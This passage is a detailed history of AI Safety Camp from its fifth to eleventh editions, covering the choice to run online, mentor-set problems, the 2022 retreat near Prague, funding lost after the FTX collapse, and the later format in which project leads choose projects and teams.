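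Another team trained a cautious agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and asks less often as it learns. In a small simulated grid with cliffs around the edge, the agent did better than its mentor and never fell off. A third team looked for ways to divide a neural network into modules that people could understand one at a time, but it ran out of time before fitting the pieces together. Most teams were still working when the summaries came out, so even four months was too short for many to finish.

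These projects show that a remote team can do machine-learning experiments. They provide much less evidence about projects that need long conversations before anyone knows what to write down, because AISC5 had none of that kind.

### Why the camp stayed online

In 2021 the organisers had little to decide, because the pandemic was still going on and they already had money for an online edition. Whether to return to a venue became a real question only later, and Steiner provides the best evidence on it from that period.

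Early in 2022, Steiner interviewed some participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (Steiner, 2022). He didn't say how many he interviewed or which editions they had attended, except that none came from AISC6, which was then under way. He didn't speak to any organisers. Ellen later apologised for this, explaining that he had mistaken Steiner's request for a survey of organisers from several programmes.

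People didn't care much whether they worked remotely or in person, though Steiner had expected them to. They tended to think they would prefer working remotely, "albeit not having tried both". Since a remote camp is also cheaper and easier to arrange, he saw this as a very strong argument for running group projects remotely. He allowed that this might hold only for machine-learning projects, and that some other type might really benefit from meeting in person. Still, he thought every type of project should at least experiment with the chat service Discord and shared documents.

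The preference is weak evidence because people who have only been on online teams are guessing about the alternative, and those who strongly wanted to meet in person were less likely to apply to an online edition. The interviews do show that the online participants did not strongly want a venue. They valued exciting projects, a group to work with and some outside structure to keep them going, all of which an online camp could provide. Mentors mattered less to them than Steiner had expected.

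The camp's attendance figures support a better argument for remote work, although nobody seems to have made it at the time. In each of the first four editions, between 25% and 30% of the people the organisers accepted never took part. At Madrid it was twelve out of 40, and for AISC4, which had accepted its participants for Toronto, eight out of 32. In AISC5, whose applicants knew from the start that they could take part from home, it was one out of 23. The numbers are small, and some people drop out for reasons unrelated to travel. Going online did not bring in many more applicants at first, with 39 for AISC5 compared with 36 for AISC4.

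Ellen, the camp's programme coordinator, replied at length under Steiner's post. He broadly agreed with most of it, and it had made him wonder whether the online edition could cater specifically for remote machine-learning teams. He thought conceptual research may work better through "spontaneous chats and flip-chart scribbles at a physical retreat".

This nearly reverses the founders' 2018 argument. Ellen was now suggesting, as one participant at Prague had, that people benefit most from sharing a room during early, exploratory thinking, while a team with a clear engineering task can work apart. The online editions fit Ellen's view better, since AISC5's teams did a good deal of coding and testing remotely. But that evidence doesn't test his claim about conceptual work, which he said only "may" be true.

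Ellen's second argument for meeting in person concerned the purpose of a camp. Steiner had estimated that about 35% of the camp's value lay in letting people test whether they suited alignment research, 30% in giving them a way to show their skills to future employers, and 15% in the research itself. Ellen said that this matched his impression of the first five editions. For future physical editions, he guessed that the shares for testing fit and research would swap, to 15% and 35%.

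If that were right, online editions would suit beginners finding out whether they like the work, and physical ones would suit getting results. But Ellen's own numbers make it doubtful that the venue is the cause. Three of the first five editions were residential, and he gave them the same weights as the two online ones. The physical edition he was planning in 2022 was for past participants and others with some experience of running research, who would probably produce more research wherever they worked.

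He added that connections with other participants, organisers and speakers had mattered a lot to some people's careers, and that he didn't know how to weigh this separately. This is probably the biggest thing an online camp gives up. Meeting in person also has dangers. Ellen gave the example of an end-of-camp party with alcohol where the organisers fail to check on people and someone crosses another person's boundaries. In 2019, Habryka had worried about conflict at residential camps. An online edition avoids most of these risks, but Ellen and the other organisers don't seem to have given this as a reason for staying online.

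They had also not yet decided to stay online permanently. In the same reply, Ellen wrote about "the yearly virtual edition" alongside future physical editions in Europe, the US and Asia-Pacific. Of the physical ones, only the invited retreat near Prague in October 2022 took place as a numbered edition.

The organisers made their clearest case for the online format in December 2023, while raising funds for AISC10. They argued that it let them spend donations on people's work instead of venues and plane tickets, and that participants could test their fit for a career in AI safety from their own time zone, alongside a degree or a job. In 2018 the founders had thought that a short, full-time camp suited the same people better. The better format may depend on whether someone can more easily spare ten days of holiday or four months of evenings.

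While raising money for AISC11, Ellen presented the camp in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* as a host for promising researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where much of the field is concentrated. He estimated that the organisers could run the edition with 25 projects for $40,000. The Toronto organisers had budgeted almost exactly that sum for one camp, which ended up with six teams.

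## Mentor-chosen problems and an invited retreat in 2022

In the first five editions, participants chose their own research problems. For AISC6, which ran online from 15 January to 5 June 2022, established researchers proposed the problems and applicants chose which one to apply for. AISC6 is the only edition that relied on mentors, according to Linsefors (2025) in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*. The organisers were Ellen, Kristi Uustalu, Sai Joseph and Adam Shimi, who had been on the AISC4 team that wrote about goal-directedness.

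*Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (Shimi, 2021), the call for participants, listed four of the mentors. John Wentworth was an independent alignment researcher, and Beth Barnes later founded METR, a group that measures what AI models can do. Stuart Armstrong had commented on proposals for the first camp, and Daniel Kokotajlo was known for his forecasts of AI progress. Each mentor would propose an open problem and supervise the team that took it on.

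Team members were to work one hour on a normal workday and seven hours on a weekend sprint day. The workday hours alone come to about a hundred over twenty weeks. Shimi didn't give the number of sprint days, so the total is unknown, but it was probably higher than the hundred hours Steiner estimated for a typical project. The organisers also planned talks and discussions on the field's basic ideas, how alignment research works, and how to find a job or funding.

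The camp listed the problems on its website before people applied. Some projects required no particular skills, and a few called for unusual ones such as evolutionary genetics or history. Shimi encouraged people who cared about alignment but lacked the usual background to apply for a project without requirements and learn what they needed along the way.

It is not certain who matched applicants to problems. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* (2023), a later fundraising appeal by the organisers, says that "reviewers" had often struggled to judge whether an applicant suited a specialised project. This suggests that reviewers working for the organisers did much of the selection, rather than the mentors, who knew best what their problems required.

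### Why the organisers turned to mentors

Shimi aimed the call at people who were already convinced that alignment mattered but didn't yet feel they had enough "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, to choose a problem themselves. In a reply to Steiner under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Ellen wrote that participants in the first camp already knew the field well enough to submit proposals and gather teams around them. Later editions, he wrote, admitted people who had spent less time thinking about which problems to work on.

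Ellen's other reason concerned the mentors. In earlier editions, the organisers had mostly given teams a list of willing mentors to approach once they had chosen a topic. This matched mentors and teams well for "at most a few teams per camp". A mentor could end up advising on someone else's question that was only loosely related to their own work. Ellen wrote that the organisers had rearranged the format for AISC6 "to serve our mentors better". Mentors who set the problems would at least be supervising work they wanted done.

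The camp's ratings support the second reason better than the first. AISC5 participants rated topic generation 4.06 out of 5 but "Mentors + getting feedback" only 3.58, the lowest score for any part of the edition that the organisers arranged. However, the high score for topic generation doesn't show that the topics were good, because a newcomer without research taste may not notice that a topic is poor.

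Steiner, who had only heard about the new format, also guessed that the organisers wanted to help people who picked bad projects and got into trouble. He expected the topics to improve but was less sure that this would make up for any loss of engagement among mentors and teams, since a group may put more effort into its own idea.

### How AISC6 went

Applications rose from 39 for AISC5 to 229. The organisers interviewed 81 people and accepted 49, about one applicant in five, compared with three in five for AISC5. Of those accepted, 45 took part. AI Safety Camp counted thirteen teams in its overview and noted that a one-person team had stopped. The edition cost $3,013 to run, or $67 per participant.

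The well-known mentors may have attracted some of the new applicants, but they were probably not the main reason for the increase. AISC8 had no such list of mentors, yet 219 people applied to join its teams. Both editions had a public list of projects that people could read before applying. Interest in AI safety was also growing, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

Ellen described the teams' progress as mixed while the edition was still running. Based on recent feedback, he reported that about three mentors were a little negative about having mentored a team and three others were somewhat to very positive. He didn't give the total number of mentors, but there were thirteen teams, so there may have been more than these six.

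Half or more of the teams explored different angles from the ones their mentors had planned. This weakens the idea that a mentor can give a team a well-defined piece of work that fits into five months. It doesn't necessarily count against the mentors' problems, because researchers often change direction once they understand a question better. Steiner had suspected that the time needed for mentors' ideas might be just as hard to predict as the time needed for participants' own. Ellen thought this more likely than not, partly because teams had changed direction.

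The finished work was varied. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri (2022) discussed how to stop an AI system from causing damage that its designers never thought to forbid. They thanked Armstrong, two of the organisers and four other people for feedback. Another participant trained agents that could betray one another and studied how to penalise them for it. According to that participant's web page, *AI Safety Activities*, the project led to a paper at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety.

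One team designed a tabletop role-playing game about alignment, based on an idea by Kokotajlo. A member of the team, a 61-year-old novelist with a doctorate in symbolic AI, commented under Steiner's post that the topic was "non-serious" by the camp's standards. The novelist had joined mainly to learn and to meet people in the field, had done both, and hoped to make AI risks better known outside it. Few earlier editions would have had an obvious place for someone like this, because participants had to bring their own research idea or join someone else's.

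Others used the edition to start a research career. An alumnus at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, commented under the organisers' 2023 appeal that AISC6 had brought him into the field. He said his AISC6 research still influenced Apollo's work, and he thought his team's first follow-up grant had been $125,000. Linsefors mentions another participant who doubted they were clever enough for AI safety research, joined AISC6 to try it, and is now a full-time researcher. People volunteered these success stories or organisers chose to repeat them, and neither person credits the mentors in particular.

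### Did the mentors make a difference?

The participants who had told Steiner that mentoring mattered little to them came from earlier editions, in which teams chose their problems before looking for a mentor. Most mentors in those editions put in few hours. The teams made the decisions, and a typical mentor was "an occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report. Steiner judged this help useful but not crucial.

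AISC6 participants rated mentors and feedback at 4.11, up from 3.58. The rise fits Steiner's explanation, because a mentor who has set a research problem has more reason to spend time on it, but it may not mean that the new format fixed the earlier problem. Only 19 of the 45 participants filled in the feedback form, compared with 18 of 22 for AISC5, and people who were unhappy or had drifted away from their team were probably less likely to reply. The question also covers feedback from anyone, and Schimpf and Fluri's thanks show that a team could get comments from several people besides its mentor.

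The other scores were mixed. Average satisfaction stayed at 4.16. Participants felt slightly more productive (3.53, up from 3.32) and were more likely to recommend the camp to a friend. Their rating of communication and information fell from 4.36 to 3.95, perhaps because the number of participants had doubled. If participants had most needed mentoring, overall satisfaction should have risen along with the mentoring score. It didn't, which slightly supports Steiner's view, though there were too few replies to be decisive.

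Ellen guessed that the mentors' heavier involvement in AISC6 was somewhat more likely than not to increase total research output in the long run. He was comparing it with a lighter arrangement in which a mentor briefly comments on a team's proposal and later on its draft, much as the founders had planned in 2018. Within the five months, he agreed with Steiner that supervision wouldn't increase output compared with the mentor and the team working on separate topics. The long-run gain might come partly from mentors finding collaborators, and he thought that about two participants would probably go on working with their mentors.

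He also thought that mentors could help teams get more done when they worked from established approaches to alignment, but that these teams would be less likely to find an important new approach. The retreat he was planning for the autumn was meant for research that looked for new approaches.

### The retreat near Prague

AISC7 met from 9 to 18 October 2022 at an eco-centre in Louti, the village that had hosted the Prague camp in 2018. Ellen and Uustalu organised it. Under the plan Ellen described in May, some past participants and reviewers with experience of running research would each host a "research space" and invite independent researchers to explore a neglected area together. Each host would in effect choose both the subject and the people, as project leads did in AISC8 three months later, though the organisers don't appear to have presented AISC7 as a trial of that format.

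Steiner had argued that short, fixed-length programmes favour projects with predictable results, such as engineering, because conceptual work involves a lot of "flailing around" and people are reluctant to start it when they have to present something by a set date. He imagined a range of programmes from AI Safety Camp to a research lab, differing in pay, selection and project length. Ellen placed AISC7 nearer the lab. He expected that editions on less-explored areas would need more one-to-one contact, and more hours a week or more time, than the part-time online edition provided.

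Ellen also worried that people in AI safety tended to come from similar scientific and Western backgrounds and reason in similar ways, and so could all miss the same thing. His examples of overlooked research were arguments that alignment is impossible and approaches to alignment based on human biology. He had a stake in the first example, because his own research, according to his Manifund profile, sets out reasons why the problem of controlling advanced AI would be unsolvable.

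The retreat was smaller than planned. Ellen had expected about six research spaces over roughly two months, from September to October. The organisers' overview lists three spaces and ten days, with eleven people on site and a twelfth working remotely. The remaining weeks may have been online preparation. There is no public explanation for the drop in spaces.

| | AISC6 | AISC7 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Online | Louti, near Prague |
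| Length | About 20 weeks, part-time | 10 days |
| Entry | 229 applications | Invitation only |
| People who took part | 45 | 11 on site, 1 remote |
| Groups | 13 teams | 3 research spaces, about 6 planned |
| Cost per person | $67 | About $2,000 |

The overview gives AISC7's planned budget as $24,320 but no exact final figure, only that the organisers spent close to that amount. The 2018 camp in Louti had cost €14,762 for more than twice as many people. Neither entry breaks down the costs, but the higher cost per person may come from travel or higher prices. At $2,000 each, bringing together the 45 participants of AISC6 would have cost $90,000.

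The organisers only collected feedback in person, so AISC7 has no ratings to compare with those of other editions. Ellen had guessed that physical editions would produce more research, and AISC7 was the camp's one chance to test this. The organisers don't seem to have published anything comparing results from the three spaces with those of the online teams.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his associates gave large sums to effective altruist causes. In February 2022, they set up the Future Fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future. By July, the fund had given AI Safety Camp $290,000, according to the EA Forum topic page. That was almost half of the $600,000 the page lists from the camp's three main funders, and more than either of the other two had given.

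The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, about three weeks after the retreat ended. FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* (2022). Of this, $500 million went to the AI company Anthropic, and the other recipients, including the camp, shared the rest. The people running the Future Fund told grantees that it would probably be unable to honour many promised grants, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

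Grantees who had already received their money were also in difficulty, because the people winding up a bankrupt company can sue to recover some of its earlier payments and repay its creditors. Charities could therefore owe back FTX grants they had already spent. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000, most of what the fund had given it, to cover such claims.

The organisers had promised stipends to the people at the retreat and didn't pay them. The reason listed in the overview, beside the cost per participant, is "given FTX". With the stipends, the retreat would have cost more than the listed $2,000 per participant. FTX's collapse can't explain why only three research spaces opened, because the retreat was over before anyone knew the money was at risk.

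Early in 2023, the organisers sent a short application to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, asking it to replace the FTX money. It refused, as it did with at least one other organisation that trains people for the field, according to Ellen. In June 2023 the camp froze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Ellen then ran AISC9 as volunteers. In the 2023 appeal they described the frozen grant and the frozen salaries close together but did not state outright that one caused the other, though losing the use of $255,000 would have made it hard to pay three people.

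The risk of having to repay the money has since fallen. According to a later EA Forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for such claims has passed. A commenter with a grant in New Zealand cautioned that other countries' laws may allow more time. The organisers don't appear to have announced what happened to the frozen $255,000.

### Why no later edition met in person

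The organisers don't seem to have published a reason for holding no in-person edition after AISC7. The closest they came was in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an appeal from more than a year after the retreat, where they wrote that they "might also restart the in-person version" if they had enough money. The decision would also depend on an outside evaluation, then under way, comparing the impact of the online and in-person editions.

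So the organisers had not ruled out a return, and lack of money is the most likely reason it didn't happen. When they wrote the appeal, they had nothing left for salaries, and all their example budgets were for online editions. The cheapest came to $58,000, almost all of it pay for two organisers. An in-person edition would also have needed a venue, food and perhaps travel.

The evaluation may not have settled the question either. To estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers, the evaluators looked at AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, which were far enough in the past for people to have published since. All three also took place online, which the evaluators hoped would reduce differences caused by location and organisation. But without an in-person edition for comparison, the estimate couldn't show whether participants would have done better at a venue.

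## Why project leads now choose the projects and the teams

On 5 January 2023, less than three months after the retreat near Prague, AI Safety Camp published fourteen project proposals for AISC8 and invited people to apply to the ones they liked. Each proposal came from a research lead, who would pick the team. Two of the leads, Ellen and Linsefors, were organisers. Ellen proposed an inquiry into uncontrollable AI, and Linsefors proposed a literature review on how human values arise in the brain. The announcement explained how the new arrangement would work but not why the organisers had chosen it.

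Two years later, in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors called the research lead format "a solution to a practical problem". In AISC1 to AISC5, the organisers first admitted participants, who then brainstormed ideas together and formed teams around the ones they liked. This was hard to coordinate, and the members of some teams only superficially wanted the same thing. Now people suggest projects first, and the organisers help them write a plan that makes clear what joining would involve. Anyone can read the plans before applying, so each team has a direction from the start.

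She also said that letting leads choose their own teams saves the organisers a lot of work, which has let the camp grow. Another reason she gave was that the camp shouldn't depend on senior researchers, partly because there are still few of them.

### What the organisers said at the time

Linsefors helped run AISC1 but none of the next six editions, so her first-hand experience of the old process came from 2018, when the organisers tried to choose people, topics and teams all at once. She didn't follow the camp closely in between, and found Steiner's 2022 essay about the camp by chance after AISC9 had started. But Ellen helped run almost every edition she missed, and he commented on a draft of her 2025 post, so he probably agreed with her description.

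The organisers must have recruited the AISC8 leads in the last months of 2022, when 22 people applied. The earliest public call for leads found is from autumn 2023, when AI Safety Camp told prospective AISC9 leads, "Your project is totally in your hands", and described the organisers as "just there at the start". The call makes the division of work clear but doesn't give the reasons for it.

The closest evidence from before the change is Ellen's May 2022 reply under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, where he still presented the mentor format as an improvement, despite its mixed results. He also wrote that he didn't tend to think of the camp as "a scaleable machine" that turns more money and people into more research, so growth may not have been his main reason for changing the format a few months later.

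The organisers explained the change in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, published in December 2023. They said that team applications had been the most time-intensive part of running the camp, and that research leads spared them from competing for mentors. They didn't mention brainstorming or badly matched teams, the problem Linsefors put first in 2025. She may have been giving a fuller history, but this reason appears only in her retrospective account.

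### Participants' ratings of the old process

The feedback forms for the first five editions include separate questions about how participants came up with topics and how they formed teams. These are the average scores out of 5 that AI Safety Camp gives in its overview:

| Edition | Topic generation | Team formation | Forms returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 4.17 | 3.39 | 20 |
| AISC2 | 3.19 | 3.95 | 21 |
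| AISC3 | 3.92 | 4.27 | 25 |
| AISC4 | 4.11 | 3.83 | 19 |
| AISC5 | 4.06 | 4.22 | 19 |

The two lowest scores come from the first two camps, which fits the uncertainty over places at Gran Canaria and the confusing vote on topics at Prague. By AISC5, the last edition to work this way, both scores were above 4, so they don't show a failing process. If the organisers changed the format because participants were unhappy with brainstorming, they did so after the ratings had recovered.

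The ratings also don't show that the process was working well. With about twenty forms per edition, one person changing a 5 to a 3 moves the average by a tenth of a point. More importantly, the questions measured how participants felt about the process, while Linsefors was describing how hard it was to coordinate, which was mostly the organisers' work. People can also enjoy forming a team and discover only weeks later that they wanted different things from it. The old process had never sorted more than 28 participants, and it might have broken down with the 65 team members who joined AISC8.

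One team in Prague had no common interest, which gives some support to the claim about mismatched teams. But participants in the first three camps gave their own teams average scores between 4.12 and 4.43, so such teams were probably uncommon.

The camp had already given up brainstorming in AISC6, when mentors set the problems. The drawbacks of brainstorming can therefore explain why the organisers abandoned the format of the first five editions, but not why they later chose project leads over another round of mentors. AISC6 participants rated "team selection" at 4.37, higher than any earlier score for team formation. The organisers dropped the question for AISC8, so there is no comparable rating for the way leads chose teams.

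### Plans that applicants can read first

AISC6 had also published its problems before people applied, so this advantage didn't begin with project leads. Unlike the AISC6 mentors, though, a lead plans work they will do themselves. Many AISC6 teams had moved away from their mentors' plans. A lead's project can also change direction, but the lead is there every week and is responsible for choosing the new direction.

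The AISC8 organisers wanted applicants who could write down a few clear arguments for researching a particular topic and say how they might start. This probably filtered out people with only a passing interest. It is less clear whether the resulting teams agreed more about what they wanted, because the organisers haven't published anything that measures it. According to notes in the overview, five AISC9 projects folded and two split. The notes don't include reasons, and a project can fold because people get busy, but a published plan didn't guarantee that a team would stay together.

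Publishing the plans also makes it easy for applicants to choose the same one. Under the AISC8 announcement, a commenter noticed that many people seemed to have applied to a project on how transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, carry out search. The commenter expected most of them to be turned away and offered to organise a similar project. In the early camps, people interested in a popular topic could have split into two teams, but after AISC8 a second team needed another person who had thought months earlier of leading one.

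The public list also helps leads find collaborators. Linsefors pointed out that someone with an idea often doesn't know who would make a good collaborator, and the right people don't know about the idea. A list of many projects attracts more attention than any of them would alone. She reported that many leads were impressed by their applicants.

### Who does the interviews

The evidence on workload is better, because the overview gives the number of interviews for most editions.

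| Edition | Team applicants | Interviews | Organisers | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC5 | 39 | 28 | 5 | None |
| AISC6 | 229 | 81 | 4 | None |
| AISC8 | 219 | 118 | 3 | 14 |
| AISC10 | 418 | 258 | 3 | 31 |

Between AISC5 and AISC6, the number of interviews nearly tripled while the number of organisers fell from five to four. If the organisers did all the interviews, each did about six in AISC5 and twenty in AISC6, though outside reviewers may have done some. The organisers also had to judge whether people suited specialised projects they hadn't designed, so it is understandable that they wanted to hand this work over.

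The organisers filtered the applications for AISC8, but the project leads did the 118 interviews, about eight each, so the total doesn't show a further increase in the organisers' work. Without the leads, each of the three organisers would have had about 39. The organisers stepped back further for AISC9. In the call for team members, *AI Safety Camp 2024* (2023), they said that leads would review applications directly and that organisers would help only if a project received an overwhelming number. The overview lists 40 interviews for that edition, but the figure is too low to use because many leads hadn't kept the field up to date, according to a note in the overview.

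By AISC10 the number of interviews had more than doubled to 258, but the number of leads had also more than doubled, so each still did about eight on average. This is the strongest support for any of Linsefors's reasons. Each new project comes with a lead who chooses its team, so the camp can accept more projects without organisers interviewing more people.

The organisers still have to help with the proposals. The number of people applying to lead projects rose from 22 for AISC8 to 40 for AISC9 and 51 for AISC10, and the organisers gave each applicant individual feedback. After AISC9, AI Safety Camp described this as "very staff intensive and the biggest bottleneck in our system" and asked for volunteers to help. The new format moved much of the organisers' work from judging applicants to judging plans. That is probably a better use of their time, because one improved plan helps a whole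 team, but the time this work takes still limits how large the camp can get.

### Leads instead of mentors

Linsefors accepted that an experienced mentor speeds things up, but argued that mentors aren't necessary, because otherwise nobody could have started the field of AI safety. She added that senior people in AI safety have less know-how to pass on than those in a mature field like physics, and that the field needs some newcomers to try their own ideas. The founders' example is weak evidence that a typical beginner can manage without a mentor, though, because the founders were probably unusual.

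A shortage of mentors doesn't seem to have held the camp back before the change. AISC6 found mentors for thirteen teams, and AISC8 had only one more project. The larger increase came later, with 24 leads in AISC9 and 31 in AISC10. Finding 31 mentors every year might have been hard, especially after the AISC6 mentors gave mixed feedback.

In the 2023 appeal, the organisers wrote that they were looking for "thoughtful research leads who at some point could become well-recognized researchers", not competing for "scarce mentor time". Ellen repeated this argument in January 2024. This was a change from the AISC8 announcement, which had offered applicants "an experienced research lead". The organisers dropped "experienced" from the equivalent sentence of the AISC9 call.

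Ellen was replying to a sceptical commenter under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, his appeal for money to keep the programme going. The commenter saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. One concern was that the strongest applicants might go straight to AI companies or to MATS, a full-time programme that selects promising newcomers and pairs them with well-known researchers. In that case, AI Safety Camp "might not make efficient use of mentor / PI time" (a PI, or principal investigator, leads a research group). An hour of an expert's time may achieve more with a very strong student than with an average one, so experts who mentor at the camp may be wasting some of their time.

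Linsefors replied that this missed the point. MATS draws on a small pool of well-known mentors and has to make the most of them, while the camp takes leads "you've never heard of" who are happy to give their time in exchange for extra help with their own projects. She agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average. But she argued that programmes like MATS would be the only ones worth running only if top talent were all that mattered and those programmes never rejected anyone worth accepting. Some people had gone on from the camp to MATS, which she took as proof that the camp reaches people whom MATS doesn't yet recognise. They may also have improved at the camp, which would be another argument for it.

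Her reply works well for a little-known researcher who would be doing the project anyway and now has a team to help. It works less well for established researchers, whom the organisers also invite to apply. In its December 2024 fundraiser, AI Safety Camp said that it helps "experienced researchers form new collaborations". Interviewing applicants and working in a team every week probably takes these researchers much longer than advising a team from outside, so the objection still applies to them, though they can decide for themselves whether a few months of help is worth the time.

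If the leads aren't established researchers, the opposite worry is that beginners will be leading beginners. Linsefors raised this herself and called it "not a trivial question". She answered that leading a project is much easier than mentoring people, because the lead only has to suggest a project, plan it and see it through. The organisers also require a written plan and help with it when necessary, and leads must work on their own projects, which she thought largely made up for their lack of experience.

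The organisers had little time to help leads with their plans. Linsefors said in the same discussion that with more staff they could help leads improve their projects more. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan and no large risk of doing harm, as long as the lead had thought about how it could reduce the danger from AI. She called this a "lets try everything" approach, reasoning that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet. In the 2023 appeal, the organisers listed "not being selective enough of projects" among the likely causes of failure. They were working as volunteers that year and had rejected about a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest.

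There isn't much evidence on how the projects compared with those set by mentors. One AISC8 participant told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing something else with the time. But the Apollo Research employee who had entered the field through AISC6 looked at the AISC9 projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those in his own edition. He also thought the research lead structure had some chance of being "actually scalable". He had just given the camp €5,000, and he said he hadn't spent much time on the comparison.

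### What participants gave up

Linsefors conceded in 2025 that "something was lost" when the camp stopped letting everyone take part in inventing projects, though she thought the change was worth it. She didn't say what was lost, but the most obvious loss is practice in choosing a research question. This matters because deciding what to work on is a large part of research, and she ranks learning by doing as the programme's main purpose.

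The organisers had already taken this choice away from participants in AISC6. The project-led format partly restores it, since a participant can return as a lead, and a previous camp counts towards the research experience that leads need. Four of the fourteen AISC8 leads had been participants before, as had at least nine of the 31 AISC10 leads. But most team members don't come back to lead a project, and their project's question is settled before they apply.

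Some leads have tried to keep the old freedom by leaving their projects partly open and letting their teams help decide what to do, despite Linsefors's "explicit warnings of how this can go wrong". She didn't report how these projects turned out. She wanted more of them in future editions, but with higher requirements for the leads, because she considered open projects harder to run than narrowly specified ones. Open projects would bring back some of the group discussion of the early camps, but within small teams whose members had all applied to work with the same lead.

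## How a project-led edition runs

A project-led edition keeps its organisers busy for about nine months. When AISC9 ended in April 2024, AI Safety Camp published the cycle it would repeat for AISC10. The organisers would prepare in August, take applications from leads in September, help them improve their proposals in October and take applications from team members in November. Leads would interview people and choose their teams in December, and the teams would work from mid-January to mid-April. AISC11 kept to the same cycle a year later:

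| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2025 | Last day to apply as a project lead |
| 19 October | Last day for leads to improve their proposals |
| 1 November (first planned for 25 October) | Accepted plans go online, team applications open |
| 23 November (first planned for 16 November) | Team applications close |
| 21 December | Last day for leads to choose their teams |
| 10–11 January 2026 | Opening weekend |
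| 12 January–19 April | Teams work on their projects |
| 24–27 April (provisional) | Final presentations |

The plan comes from AI Safety Camp's call for leads, and the two later dates come from the AISC11 homepage. The organisers did not move the December deadline, so leads had four weeks instead of five to read applications, hold interviews and pick a team.

### What a lead has to bring

The AISC11 organisers asked leads of research projects for research experience. Leads of projects that aim to stop harmful AI development had to have overseen work in the same area, or have a solid plan to recruit teammates who had. The organisers gave the example that someone who wants to help tech workers build collective bargaining power would need to have done that kind of organising before. Every lead also had to give the camp at least ten hours a week.

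Leads can use someone else's idea, as long as they cite it and understand why it is worth pursuing. For AISC11, a person could submit two proposals but lead only one project. Two years earlier, AI Safety Camp accepted any number of proposals and let one person lead two projects, though it advised leading only one.

The experience rule seems to leave room for people with a good idea but a short CV. Tristan Williams, who led an AISC9 project, commented under Ellen's AISC11 fundraiser that he probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, a similar programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. He wrote that the camp gave him a chance because it judged him largely on his idea.

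### From first draft to public plan

Applicants write their proposal in a shared document, following a template. In the template, AI Safety Camp advises them to write for potential team members, because the camp later posts the same document on its website to recruit the team. The proposal opens with a summary of 50 to 200 words, which the organisers reuse to advertise the project.

The longest part of the proposal template covers the plan. Leads explain how success would reduce the danger from advanced AI, and what would have to be true about AI or society for that to work. They list the steps, what could go wrong, and what they would do in that case. They also describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project. A lead using this template would find it hard to write a proposal as vague as some at the 2018 Prague camp.

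Leads then name what the team will produce by the end, such as a blog post, a paper, code or a web tool. They also have to say whether the project could make the world worse, for example by helping AI companies build more capable systems. If the worst realistic outcome is that the team achieves nothing, the organisers consider the project to have no downside risk.

The last part covers the team, which normally has three to five members, including the lead. Leads state how many hours they will work, what every member must be able to do, which skills they themselves lack, and whom they would recruit if they could have anyone.

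Few applicants get their proposal right at the first attempt, and the organisers don't expect them to. The organiser whose interests are closest to the proposal works on it with the applicant, mostly by commenting on the document. Former leads and a few other trusted people comment too. For AISC11, everyone who applied on time was guaranteed at least one call with an organiser. Applicants had three weeks to respond to the advice, and the organisers judged only the revised version.

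The organisers judged each project proposal on four things. The project had to make the world safer if it succeeded. A remote team had to be able to finish it in three months, so the organisers suggested that people with very ambitious ideas choose a smaller goal for the camp. They turned down any project that seemed likely to advance AI capabilities more than safety. They also considered whether the project lead had the skills, time and commitment to finish it, because they would be recruiting other people on the lead's behalf.

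The organisers accept every proposal that meets a minimum standard. Commenting under the AISC11 fundraiser, Chris Leong, who led an AISC10 project, thought this standard too low. He argued that newcomers can't be expected to tell which directions are worth pursuing, and that they would learn how to think about impact if every project had to make a strong case for its own. Linsefors answered that the organisers already required a case that makes sense, so the two probably disagreed only about how strong the case must be. AI Safety Camp has promised stricter checks on research assumptions for AISC12, which is closer to what Leong wanted.

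### Joining a team

AISC11 had 27 public projects. Applicants could apply to the ones they liked or submit one general application for all of them. The organisers warned them that the projects rested on different beliefs about AI, so applicants had to decide for themselves which projects they believed in. Some leads assumed that developers can align an AI system with human wishes without too much trouble, while others thought a fully autonomous AI could never stay safe and that nobody should build one.

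Project leads set the entry requirements, which varied widely. The lead of the project on probes wanted people who could program in Python but described the work as very easy, with almost no background knowledge needed. Jobst Heitzig, who was designing AI agents that try to increase human power instead of pursuing a fixed goal, wanted a solid grasp of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions. The lead of a project on consumer pressure against AI companies closed it to "rationalists, transhumanists, etc." because it was about the values of most people. Much of the AI safety field began in the rationalist community, so the organisers evidently let leads decide whom to exclude.

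After the deadline, leads read the applications, interview the applicants they prefer and choose among them. In AISC9, interviews ran from 1 to 22 December, and AI Safety Camp promised every applicant a decision by 28 December. It also suggested that applicants write with the lead of their favourite project in mind.

Not every published plan becomes a team. AI Safety Camp advertised 29 projects for AISC9, and *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* reports that 26 were under way by late January 2024. When AI Safety Camp published the AISC10 list, two projects had a plan but still needed a lead to go ahead. One was a white paper on a worldwide pause on very large training runs, and the other was a series of video advertisements for Stop AI. The video project probably found a lead, since the AISC10 results include a team that made short videos about AI companies and handed out flyers in San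 Francisco.

### Who does what in a team

The project lead works on the project like everyone else on the team, but also tracks its milestones and makes a new plan when the current one fails.

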